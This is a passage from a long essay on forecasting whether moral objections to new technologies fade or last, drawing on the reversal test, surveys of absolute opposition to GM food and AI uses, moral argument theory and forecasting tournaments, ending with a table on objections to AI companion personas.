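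Bostrom and Ord accept that there are sometimes good reasons to keep a quantity at its current level. Evolution may have set it at a good level, as it probably has with the size of the heart relative to the body. The trouble of changing may outweigh the benefit, which may be why the United States keeps its old units of measurement. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Or the objector may believe that we have duties only to people who will exist whatever we decide.

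To answer objections to its first test, "The Reversal Test" (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) adds a second. In this scenario, a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a permanent enhancement would exactly cancel the damage. Most people would accept the enhancement. Years later the poison clears, and everyone will become cleverer unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves without ever being poisoned, so it is hard to say why that enhancement would have been bad.

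Women who disapproved of IVF in 1978 commonly called it unnatural. One way to test that complaint is to ask whether they also wanted doctors to stop treatments already in use, such as fertility drugs and surgery on blocked fallopian tubes. If they did not, they needed to explain why the level of medical intervention just before Louise Brown's birth was exactly right. Some objectors could pass this test. Those worried about birth defects could point to the risk. The Vatican, which already condemned contraception and insemination with donor sperm, would have welcomed less intervention. Its objection has lasted, while the general complaint about unnaturalness has faded.

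The result is hypothetical, because nobody put the question to the women in 1978, and it is easy to guess answers that fit what happened later. It also depends on the choice of quantity. A woman could have replied that she didn't care how much doctors helped, only whether they made embryos outside the body, and a yes-or-no question has no middle level to defend. Bostrom and Ord designed the test only for quantities that vary continuously and for objections about consequences. Somebody who thinks that fertilisation in a dish is wrong in itself would reject IVF even to make up for a poison that caused infertility, so the second test could not be applied to them.

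Other philosophers doubt that favouring the status quo is always a bias. G. A. Cohen argued that it is reasonable to want to keep a valuable thing, even if we could replace it with something slightly better. We feel this way about old buildings and old friends.

A forecaster also can't use the test to determine whether an objection will last. Sousa would have passed because he would have welcomed fewer phonographs, but his fear for amateur music still faded. Kass chaired the presidential bioethics council that expressed misgivings in 2003 about greatly extending human life. The council said it didn't want shorter lives either and didn't regard the present span as ideal. Bostrom and Ord replied that it therefore needed to argue for keeping the present span. Failing to do so is grounds for suspicion, but Kass would answer that people often can't put their best reasons into words.

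People who are used to something can also fail the test. A Stockholm driver who opposed the congestion charge in 2005 and opposed abolishing it in 2011 preferred the existing arrangement both times. If she believed congestion was unchanged, she would have found it hard to justify either opinion by the charge's results.

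## Asking objectors whether benefits would change their minds

Bostrom and Ord's tests don't work on people who think a practice is wrong whatever its results. Psychologists have tried to identify these people by describing a practice, telling respondents to suppose that it is safe and useful, and asking whether they would still ban it. Researchers treat a yes as a sign of a moral objection. The question is easy to ask while a technology is still new, so it would be useful if the answer also predicted how long an objection will last.

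### Protected values

In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. Somebody might say that no sum could justify letting a species die out. People who hold such a value often add that the amount doesn't matter (quantity insensitivity), so destroying one species is as wrong as destroying two. They may also say that the act would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it (universalism).

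Hardly anyone could follow a protected value literally. A person who refused to put human life at any risk for convenience couldn't drive to the shops. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people often gave up their absolute statements after thinking of exceptions, or when the harm was small and unlikely and the benefit large. So a respondent who ticks "no matter how great the benefits" may only mean that she can't think of a great enough benefit.

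The experiment on paying kidney donors produced a similar result, since the share of firm opponents depended on the terms of payment.

### Genetically modified food

Researchers have argued longest about using this method for genetically modified (GM) food. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) analysed the answers of 859 Americans recruited in the summer of 2013 to match the population by age, gender and income. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. One was "I do not oppose this", and another was that the practice should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

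Fifty-six people agreed with two contradictory statements, and the researchers excluded them. Of the remaining 803, 64% opposed genetic engineering. Of those opponents, 71% agreed that it should be banned regardless of its benefits. The researchers called this group absolutists, and they made up 46% of the 803.

Most Americans know very little about biotechnology, and say so, yet many firmly oppose GM food. Scott and colleagues thought that absolute values would explain this, since people weighing risks and benefits would presumably be less sure. The absolutists were also more disgusted by descriptions of people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk. Their disgust averaged 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 among other opponents and 2.6 among supporters.

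For three of the four foods, participants were more disgusted when the person in the story didn't know the food was modified. The researchers suspected that participants were reacting to deception by the sellers. If so, a label could answer that part of the objection. Congress passed a law requiring one in 2016.

The survey also asked about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and 72% of participants were classified as absolute opponents. They were probably expressing strong disapproval, since it is hard to believe that nearly three-quarters of Americans would let people starve to save a dolphin. The survey had not asked them to consider a case where people would starve without the fishing.

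Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein (2016) made this kind of criticism in *No Absolutism Here*, a commentary published with the study. They asked readers whether governments should prohibit child prostitution no matter how great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, but mainly because they can't imagine it having benefits, and they oppose it because it harms children. Gray and Schein thought opponents of GM food had answered in the same way, and could find no anti-GM pamphlet, book or website that condemned the food while admitting it did some good.

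They also reanalysed the original data and found that perceived risk predicted support for restrictions on GM food slightly better among absolutists (a coefficient of 0.56) than among other opponents (0.41). If absolutists ignored consequences, their support shouldn't depend much on how risky they thought GM food was. Disgust hardly predicted support once the analysis accounted for risk and anger.

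This weakens the claim that absolutists ignore harm, but it doesn't show that fear of harm came first. Someone who already hates GM food will readily believe it causes cancer. Scott and colleagues had pointed out that beliefs about risk may follow from an attitude instead of producing it, and a single survey can't show which came first.

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* later tested the question itself in five studies. Many supposed absolutists had either misunderstood the statement about a ban or couldn't validly answer it. After the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't answer it, almost no absolutists remained. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to accept it there.

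These experiments are the best evidence that a yes doesn't mean what it appears to mean. But the people who can't imagine safe GM food still matter a good deal to a forecaster. Suppose a man would eat GM bread if it were safe, but will never believe a scientist who says it is. Strictly speaking, he is not consequence-insensitive, but in practice he will oppose GM bread for as long as someone who thinks it wrong in principle, and no trial or safety record will change his mind.

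The two sides also disagreed about whether disgust plays a role in opposition to GM food. Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, argued that the link between the two vanishes when researchers measure disgust properly, as the urge not to put something in one's mouth. People often call anything they dislike "disgusting".

The original researchers replied with surveys in more countries. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) questioned 1,599 people for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* and classed 81% of American opponents, 87% of German opponents and 93% of French opponents as consequence-insensitive. Compared with other opponents, these people were less willing to eat the food, wanted more restrictions on it and were readier to campaign against it. So the question does identify people who feel more strongly and say they would do more,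 even if few of them meant their answer literally.

In a 2019 talk titled *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, the same researchers reported trying to change the minds of absolutists, people who had said that no benefit could change their view. Reading a counter-argument on moral grounds changed the minds of 31% of them, while arguments about safety, naturalness and playing God changed between 9% and 18%. The talk doesn't show whether these changes lasted.

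### Jobs that people want to keep human

Simon Friis and James Riley asked about work instead of food, and found that the share of occupations most people would automate rose from 30% with current AI to 58% with an imagined AI that was better and cheaper. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes how the survey worked. Each respondent read standard descriptions of ten occupations and said, for each kind of AI, whether it should assist with the job's core tasks or take them over.

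Friis and Riley measured moral objections separately. They asked respondents to rate seven statements about each occupation, including one that they would feel betrayed to discover AI doing the work, and averaged the ratings into a repugnance score from 1 to 7. An occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its score lay above 4, the neutral midpoint. About 12% of occupations qualified.

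Clergy score highest in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, at 5.91, just ahead of childcare workers, at 5.86. Couples and family therapists, administrative law judges, and athletes score between 5.5 and 5.7. File clerks score lowest, at 2.17. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) adds funeral directors and artists to the occupations that people want to protect.

The 12% figure is imprecise. Only about 25 people rated each occupation (23,570 ratings across 940 occupations), so the confidence intervals are wide. If Friis and Riley had recruited more people, the intervals would have been narrower, and some occupations scoring slightly above 4 would probably have joined the repugnant group. The rise from 30% to 58% is much too large to be noise, but with 25 raters, a particular occupation can easily end up on the wrong side of a majority.

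Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance comes from doubts about performance. Their conclusion is supported by the small number of occupations that scored as repugnant. But 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation with current AI, and 42% still lacked it when raters imagined a better and cheaper AI. The improvement therefore produced majority support for only about two-fifths of the occupations that had lacked it. Roughly another two-fifths, such as nuclear reactor operators and bakers, still lacked it even though they didn't count as repugnant. Some raters may not have believed in the imagined AI, and others may have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs.

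The idea of a machine outperforming a priest is also unclear. If part of a priest's job is to be a fellow human being, no machine can do it better, and a respondent who rejects the idea is doubting that the benefit is possible rather than ignoring it, much like Gray and Schein's opponents of GM food. The same is true of athletes. Motorcycles have been faster than sprinters for over a century but haven't replaced them.

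Asking about whole occupations also hides differences between tasks. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI, and found that they accepted it for some tasks but not others. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer accepted AI-made infographics but not AI-made pictures of products for sale, because customers have to be able to trust the seller. Similarly, in Friis and Riley's survey, support for AI that assists workers was about 94%, even with current capabilities. Most objections seem to be to particular uses, and in the five histories, objections to one use were the ones that tended not to fade.

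Riley cautioned that people could easily accept automation hypothetically but might be less comfortable once it started happening. Forecasters usually worry that firm objectors will soften, but some support could also disappear.

### How much better it would have to be

A yes-or-no question about benefits leaves respondents to guess what the benefits are. Two groups of researchers have tried more informative questions.

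Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people about possible uses of AI, such as an AI lawyer, an AI primary school teacher and a tool that gives medical advice. Each person judged five of the ten uses, explained the judgment, and completed a sentence stating what would reverse it. Someone who opposed an AI lawyer, for instance, finished the sentence "Lawyer AI should be developed if...". The researchers sorted the answers by whether people mentioned drawbacks and benefits or appealed to a rule, such as the idea that some work needs a human being. People who rejected a use appealed to rules more often than those who accepted it.

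Objectors choose their own conditions in this design, so nobody has to imagine a benefit they think is impossible. Forecasters can also use a condition like "if a qualified lawyer checks everything" to see what rule might settle the objection. But because the survey asked everyone for a condition, some people may have given one out of politeness.

Chan and Kurtis (*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) registered a plan in May to survey about 1,500 American adults on AI judges and autonomous weapons. Some respondents would consider a system that acts alone, and others one that a human can overrule. They would first say whether they preferred the system to human decision-makers if the results were equal. The survey would then raise the improvement in steps from 1% to 100% until they accepted the system. People who refused every improvement in performance, equal treatment and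 cost would count as "never-switchers".

The researchers also planned to test answers with money, as Elias and colleagues did with kidney donors. They would set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against that use of AI, and let respondents give up part of a small bonus to raise or lower the donation. If the never-switchers mostly decline to pay, their refusal is probably weaker in practice than their answers suggest. The plan has no results yet, but the steps should at least distinguish people who would switch only for a large improvement from people who would not switch for any.

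### A general attitude to AI

The research that Marginal Revolution excerpted is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues. One of those colleagues, Yoel Inbar, also worked on the GM food surveys, and the AI study used the same kind of questions.

The researchers began with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used moral language at least as much as headlines about GM food and vaccines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. This shows how quickly journalists began treating AI as a moral subject, but it is weaker evidence of how long readers will object, since the people who used moral language about COVID-19 vaccines changed sides more often than others.

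Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans about AI applications including AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed each one. Most opponents said that no benefits would change their view, that the amount of use didn't matter, and that the practice would be wrong everywhere. If just over half of each application's opponents answered this way, they would make up about 3% of the public for the least opposed application and 22% for the most opposed. Both figures are far below the 46% who opposed genetic engineering absolutely in 2013.

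One underlying factor best accounted for people's answers about the different applications, so someone who thought AI art was wrong was likely to think AI companions and AI legal tools were wrong too. The researchers take this as evidence of a general moral feeling about AI rather than separate judgments of each use. When they asked moralisers for reasons, they got mostly practical ones, and they suspect that people feel first and look for reasons afterwards.

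This can be true even though Friis and Riley found that people object to AI in a few jobs and accept it in many. Suppose one person gives AI file clerks a repugnance score of 3 and AI clergy a score of 6, and another gives them 1 and 4. The first person gives both uses higher scores, so a single factor, general hostility to AI, would describe the difference between them. But both object much more to AI clergy than to AI file clerks. A forecaster should therefore look at people's general attitude to AI to predict who will object, and at the particular use to predict what they will object to.

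A single factor doesn't have to be moral, because people who distrust technology companies, or who have hardly used AI and find all of it strange, would also give similar answers about every application. Practical reasons may also be sincere. Gray and Schein would probably say that people mention harm because they are worried about it. If the feeling is aimed at AI as a whole, it resembles the objections to photography and IVF that faded, although those histories only include technologies that survived.

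The most useful part of the research tested behaviour. The researchers invited people from two of the surveys back, one group after 75 days and the other after 573, and gave them a task in which using AI would benefit them. A one-standard-deviation increase in moralisation went with 42% less use of AI. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone who moralises AI more than five out of six people do. So the moralisers weren't just exaggerating in the survey, because they gave up a benefit to avoid AI.

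### Firm answers and lasting ones

The researchers measured moralisation in the original survey and the use of AI in the follow-up 573 days (about nineteen months) later, but they didn't report asking the moral questions again. The result therefore doesn't show that moral opposition to AI lasts that long. Some of the people who avoided AI in the task may have stopped thinking that it was wrong but never learned to use it. Any who had changed their minds completely would have weakened the link between earlier moralisation and later AI use without removing it.

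To find out whether people who object regardless of the consequences keep objecting, researchers would have to ask them the same question years apart. Almost nobody has done this. Luttrell and Togans found that people held on to moral attitudes a little better than other attitudes, but tracked them for two months at most. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, still described the subject as relatively neglected. In their own study, people judged the same cases three times, six to eight days apart. In each case, someone had to decide whether to harm one person to save several.

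Panel studies of political opinion cover much longer periods. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports on adults who answered questions ten years apart. The stability coefficient, which would be 1 if the earlier answers predicted the later ones perfectly, was 0.84 for religious attitudes and 0.82 for social ones. It was 0.52 for social attitudes in an adolescent sample. Adults evidently keep their broad moral outlook for a long time, while teenagers' views are less settled.

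These figures can be applied to AI only with a good deal of care. The adults had been hearing arguments about religion and social questions all their lives, whereas most people's opinions of AI companions are a few years old at most. A high coefficient also means only that people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone in a country became much more tolerant by the same amount, the coefficient could stay at 0.84 while objectors went from a majority to a minority. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge rose in every group, including those that had been most hostile.

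GM food provides some evidence about a whole population. Americans had been eating it for nearly twenty years by 2013, when 64% opposed genetic engineering and 46% opposed it absolutely. A 2019 talk by Inbar and colleagues gave American figures of 65% and 53%. The samples were different, so the rise in absolute opposition may not be real, but opposition shows no sign of fading. That fits the idea that consequence-insensitive objections last. Another possible explanation is that Americans never got used to GM food because they rarely knew they were eating it, and because shoppers don't notice a benefit like cheaper maize for farmers.

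By contrast, people who use an AI application can hardly avoid noticing it. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, a survey of 589 Americans, found that those with personal experience of an application rated its moral qualities more highly, though people who already approved of it were presumably more likely to try it.

Nobody asked the objectors in the earlier histories Baron and Spranca's question, but a few of them answered it anyway. Baudelaire thought that no improvement in cameras could make photography an art, and critics eventually dropped the objection. Paul Ramsey ruled out IVF permanently, and most Americans now accept it. The Vatican was just as firm and still condemns IVF. The American Medical Association's moratorium depended on evidence of safety, so the association had no reason to keep objecting once that evidence arrived.

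## Predicting opinion change from the arguments on each side

A forecaster can also look at the arguments people use instead of how firmly they object. In 2015 the Swedish researchers Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed moral argument theory, which uses the kinds of argument that fit each side of a moral dispute to predict which side will gain support and how quickly. They and their colleagues have tested it mostly on long-running issues such as divorce, homosexuality and the death penalty.

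### How the theory works

The theory starts from three assumptions:

1. People sometimes hear an argument from someone who disagrees with them, and occasionally it changes their mind.
2. Individualising arguments (from harm, fairness or liberty) can persuade almost anyone. Binding arguments (from purity, authority or loyalty) persuade only some people, whom the theory calls conservatives. It calls everyone else liberals.
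3. Only some arguments suit a given position. Supporters of same-sex marriage usually argue from fairness and liberty, and opponents from purity and authority. The position with the better individualising arguments has the "argument advantage".

Liberals therefore move towards the position with the advantage more often than away from it. Conservatives find both kinds of argument equally persuasive, so their opinion changes depend on how often they hear each position defended. As liberals change sides, conservatives hear the position with the advantage defended more often, and more of them switch to it than away from it.

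Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, put this into a simple model. Let *L* be the share of liberals who hold the position with the advantage, *C* the share of conservatives who hold it, and *P* the share of the whole population. In each period a person has a probability *d* of hearing an argument from a randomly chosen other person. If the two disagree, the listener switches with probability *s*, except that liberals leave the favoured position with the lower probability (1 − *a*) × *s*. The size of the argument advantage is *a*, which runs from just above 0 to 1. Then:

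Change in *L* = *d* × *s* × [(1 − *L*) × *P* − (1 − *a*) × *L* × (1 − *P*)]

Change in *C* = *d* × *s* × [(1 − *C*) × *P* − *C* × (1 − *P*)]

In each equation, the first product counts people who join the position and the second counts people who leave it.

In an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and 200 people in each group hold the favoured position. Let *d* be 0.2, and let *s* and *a* both be 0.5. Of the 800 liberals who reject the position, 160 hear an argument, 32 of them from a supporter, and 16 of those switch. Of the 200 liberals who hold it, 40 hear an argument, 32 of them from an opponent, but only 8 of those switch. Support among liberals rises to 208. Among conservatives, 16 people switch each way, so support stays at 200 in this period. In the next period, they hear from slightly more supporters.

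| Period | Liberals in favour | Conservatives in favour | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 20.8% | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| 20 | 35.0% | 25.4% | 30.2% |
| 50 | 57.6% | 43.7% | 50.6% |

If *a* is 0.1 instead of 0.5, only about 24% of the population holds the position after 50 periods.

In the model, everybody eventually adopts the favoured position, so no objection that rests on binding arguments alone can last. But the Amish have objected to photographs for well over a century. The model assumes that people meet at random, whereas the Amish mostly hear one another's arguments.

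### Tests against opinion polls

To measure the argument advantage, the researchers show people a moral question and a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". People tick the arguments that support their own answer and those they expect the other side to use. If 60% tick an individualising argument for one side and 10% tick it for the other, that argument scores 0.5 for the first side. The argument advantage is the average of these scores over all the individualising arguments, and it is about the same whether it is calculated from supporters' or opponents' responses.

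In 2019 Strimling and three colleagues compared the scores for 74 issues with 44 years of American polling. According to *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025), individualising arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, and binding arguments explained little. In an account from Stockholm University, Strimling says this can explain why support for gay rights grew so quickly, and that opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

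Strimling and Eriksson's 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. The researchers estimated changes in opinion from international surveys going back to the 1980s, and asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments fitted each side. The correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.87 for ten issues in one set of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen issues in another. Across all the data, it was 0.63, so the arguments explained about 40% of the variation. The correlation for binding arguments was −0.65, so positions with better binding arguments tended to lose support. Opinion also changed faster in societies where people relied more on individualising arguments.

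The view that homosexuality can be justified had an advantage of 0.57, and the odds that a person held it rose by a factor of 1.9 per decade. At that rate, support for the view in a country would rise from 30% to about 45% in ten years. The view that abortion can be justified had an advantage of 0.20, and at its average rate, support would rise from 30% to about 35% over the same period.

Some of the theory's predictions were also clearly wrong. Arguments from fairness strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for doing so fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people reacted to rising immigration, which is not part of the theory. The individualising arguments for parents beating their children are weak, yet acceptance of the practice rose slightly in the 35 countries with data. Forecasts about AI could go wrong as the immigration prediction did,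 because the technology is also changing while people argue about it.

### Do the arguments persuade anyone?

The polls show that opinion moved in the predicted direction, but they don't show that arguments caused the change. Jansson and Strimling tested whether arguments change opinions with 375 Americans recruited online in 2018. Participants rated their agreement with nine positions, such as support for same-sex marriage, on a scale from −100 to 100. About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to read an individualising argument for each position, a binding argument for each, or no argument. Participants then rated the positions again.

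For example, the individualising argument for same-sex marriage was that a ban discriminates against gay people, and the binding argument was that marriage makes society more stable. After people read individualising arguments, agreement with the positions rose 5.6 points among liberals and 5.7 among conservatives. After binding arguments, it rose 4.5 points among conservatives but fell 5.5 among liberals. Agreement also fell 3.3 points among liberals who read no argument, and the difference between the two groups of liberals was small enough to be chance.

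The results fit the theory's second assumption, but the effects are small and come from participants reading a few sentences once. Nobody checked whether the participants still held their new opinions a month later. The binding arguments for three of the nine positions also moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction, which the theory doesn't predict.

Binding arguments may also circulate less. In a pilot study of 88 people, Jansson and Strimling found that liberals used a higher proportion of individualising arguments than conservatives did when asked to argue for a position. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* reports that liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights when it used binding language.

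### Abortion and other hard cases

Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues point out in *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology* that American opinion on abortion has barely moved while opinion on gay rights has changed dramatically. Supporters of abortion rights argue that bans harm women and take away their freedom, while opponents argue that abortion kills a child. Because both arguments are individualising, neither side has much of an advantage, and the theory predicts slow change. Nautilus quotes the researchers as saying that harm and fairness are also "much less clear-cut" in disputes over suicide and affirmative action.

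The two sides of the abortion dispute worry about harm to different parties. *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) reports research suggesting that liberals and conservatives both base their morality on preventing harm but differ in their assumptions about who is vulnerable. Disagreement about who is vulnerable also underlies the lasting disputes over brain death and discarded embryos. By contrast, the complaint that IVF is unnatural is a binding argument, and it faded as approval of IVF grew. These cases fit the theory well, but they are weak evidence for it because their outcomes were already known.

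Human cloning is harder for the theory to explain. Much of the opposition to it rests on repugnance, which the theory would class as binding, yet about as many Americans call it wrong now as in 2001. Some opponents also use individualising arguments, such as Kass's point that the child can't consent. Nobody seems to have measured the argument advantage for cloning. Opinion may also have stayed stable because few people argue in favour of cloning. Strimling told Nautilus that campaigners need effective arguments but must also "make sure that the questions are being discussed".

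### Choosing harm arguments to fit an opinion

The theory assumes that arguments change opinions, but people may form an opinion first and look for arguments afterwards. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance*, describes seven studies by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues on abortion and decriminalising sex work, with 3,431 American participants in total. Supporters and opponents both said harm was highly important to their view, but how much people cared about harm in general didn't predict which side they took. A general concern for fairness predicted support, and a concern for purity predicted opposition.

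The researchers then told some participants that decriminalising sex work increased harm and others that it reduced harm. Opponents who read that it increased harm rated harm as highly important to their position, while those who read that it reduced harm played harm down and stressed other concerns, such as purity. Opponents had apparently used harm to defend an opinion they held for other reasons.

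This weakens the theory as an account of why an individual holds a view, but it matters less for predictions about a population, which require only that a few people change their minds when they hear a good argument. Morgenroth's participants, both Republicans and Democrats, also thought harm arguments would be the most convincing to their political opponents, which fits the assumption that such arguments appeal to everyone.

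A more serious problem is that, over decades, changes in opinion may change which arguments people find plausible. In 1977 the singer Anita Bryant campaigned against a gay rights law in Florida under the name Save Our Children, an argument from harm. Few people find that argument plausible today, so a present-day survey probably gives gay rights a larger advantage than a 1977 survey would have. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the arguments only recently, and assume the advantages have stayed roughly the same.

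That assumption is particularly doubtful for a new technology, because people learn new facts about it. In 1972 critics of IVF had a strong argument that it might harm the child, but studies of children born through IVF later weakened that argument.

### One hundred uses of AI

Members of the same research group used a different method to study AI. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses and ways of treating AI. Each person saw twelve, drawn at random from either the fifty personal or the fifty organisational ones. Participants first ticked which of five qualities applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

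Thanking an AI assistant had the highest average rating, 6.01, and letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest, 1.31. The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variance in the average ratings when the researchers fitted an equation to 99 of the uses, predicted the rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for every use. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%.

The same people ticked the qualities and gave the ratings, minutes apart, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked "dishonest" just to express disapproval. To check for this, the researchers measured each quality by averaging the answers of people who found the use acceptable with those of people who found it unacceptable. The five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variance, about half as much as before.

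These percentages describe average ratings. Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual people's ratings, so the equation predicts which uses the public will dislike much better than it predicts what any one person will think.

For the 40 personal uses, the equation starts at 3.90 and adds or subtracts an amount for each quality, depending on the share of people who ticked it. For example, 84% of people thought using AI to make an online dating profile more attractive was dishonest, and 35% thought it was unnatural. With the other three qualities included, the equation gives a rating of 3.44. The actual average rating was 3.23.

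The table below uses a hypothetical assistant that writes condolence letters and signs them with the user's name. The coefficients are from the preprint, but the shares of people ticking each quality are invented. In this example, people have got used to the assistant after some years, and the share who call it unnatural has dropped from 80% to 20%, but the share who call it dishonest has not changed.

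| Quality | Coefficient | Share at first (invented) | Share later (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | +2.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk | −1.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dishonesty | −1.16 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unnaturalness | −1.59 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reduced accountability | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Predicted rating** | | **2.96** | **3.91** |

The rating rises by almost a point, to just below the neutral rating of 4. If users also started telling recipients that an AI had written the letter, and the share who called it dishonest dropped from 60% to 10%, the rating would rise by another 0.58, to 4.49. The same drop would add more, about 1.14 points, for organisational uses, where the coefficient for dishonesty is −2.27.

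The example treats differences between uses as if they showed what happens to one use over time. The survey measured opinion only once, so the coefficients themselves may change. It is also a guess that a use can become familiar without seeming less dishonest, since people who had experience of a use were less likely to call it unnatural, and less likely to call it dishonest or risky too.

People with experience of an AI use generally found it more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones. People choose most personal uses themselves, while an employer or company often chooses the organisational ones. The weaker correlation for organisational uses suggests that part of the link comes from people trying things they already approve of. The remaining correlation is consistent with familiarity reducing objections but doesn't prove it, because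 people can still avoid some organisational uses.

### How well anyone forecasts attitudes

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) tested moral argument theory by registering forecasts for 102 moral opinions. They did this before the release of the next wave of the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The pandemic had delayed the survey, which ran from December 2020 to May 2021 and covered 60 of those opinions.

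The theory predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the items, compared with 60% for a forecast that extended past trends and the 50% expected from guessing. But it explained only 13% of the variance in the size of the changes. Its typical error (root mean square) was about 5.4 percentage points, the same as for extending past trends, compared with about 5.7 points for a forecast of no change since 2018.

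Some of the error came from outside the theory. The pollsters had switched from interviews in people's homes to a mostly online survey, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Opinion on race, policing and free speech also shifted after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol. When the researchers left out 14 items connected with those events, the theory correctly predicted the direction of change for 76% of the rest and explained 39% of the variance. They chose those items after seeing the data, so the original result is the fairer test.

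The theory did better over a longer period. In predictions of 2018 opinion from polls up to 2010, its typical error was about 4.5 points, compared with 5.3 for extending trends and 6.7 for predicting no change. But the researchers measured the arguments much later than 2010, so a forecaster in 2010 could not have made the same prediction.

Experts did worse in a large contest. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted changes in American society, on topics including political polarisation, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias. In the first, 86 teams received past data on their chosen topics and submitted 359 forecasts, each covering the next twelve months. The second began six months later, and teams could use newer data.

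The organisers compared the teams with simple statistical models. One used the average of past values, one predicted that next month would be much like this month, and one extended a straight line through past data. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these models or than members of the public who made the same forecasts. A parallel study of psychologists' predictions produced similar results. In PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), one of the researchers called the tournament results "similarly disappointing".

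The tournaments suggest that a forecaster's expertise is a poor reason to trust a forecast, especially one that hasn't beaten a guess of no change. They don't show that long-range forecasts are hopeless, because they covered only twelve months, during the first year of the pandemic, and moral opinions usually change over decades.

Teams tended to be more accurate if they knew the subject, combined several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. For many uses of AI, data on public reactions go back only a few years. Strimling and colleagues note that their method can work without earlier polls on an issue, as long as somebody measures the arguments on each side. The survey of 100 AI uses asked which qualities each use had but didn't ask which arguments people would use for and against it.

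## Forecasting reactions to AI personas

Nobody has measured which moral arguments fit each side of the disputes about AI companions, simulated relatives or synthetic actors. Forecasters therefore can't use moral argument theory to predict how these disputes will go, the way researchers did for gay rights, and have to make a rougher judgment from several signs.

The sign that did best in the historical comparison was whether people objected to one use of a technology or to the technology as a whole. It is little help in forecasting reactions to AI personas, because nearly every objection to a persona is to one use of AI, so the sign predicts that nearly all of them will last. But people who thought one application of AI was wrong tended to think others were too. Some complaints about AI girlfriends may therefore be complaints about AI in general, which the sign predicts will fade.

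The table uses three other signs: whether people call the persona unnatural, which side has the better arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, and how the closest earlier objection ended. "Lasts" also covers objections that end in a rule. The entries in the arguments column are guesses.

| Objection | Unnaturalness suggests | Arguments suggest | Closest earlier objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companions harm children | Lasts | Lasts | IVF may harm the child (faded) |
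| Companions pretend to care | Lasts | Lasts | Recordings pose as live performances (lasted) |
| Companions leave people lonelier | Lasts | Unclear | Records will end amateur music (faded) |
| Love with a machine is counterfeit | Fades | Fades | IVF is unnatural (faded) |
| The dead never agreed to a simulation | Lasts | Lasts | Advertisers use portraits without asking (settled by a rule) |
| Simulating the dead is ghoulish | Fades | Fades | Shows with dead singers are ghoulish (open) |
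| Synthetic performers take work | Lasts | Unclear | Records take musicians' pay (settled by a rule) |
| Audiences aren't told | Lasts | Lasts | Recordings pose as live performances (lasted) |
| A machine can't be an artist | Lasts | Fades | Photographs are not art (faded) |

### How many people have an AI companion

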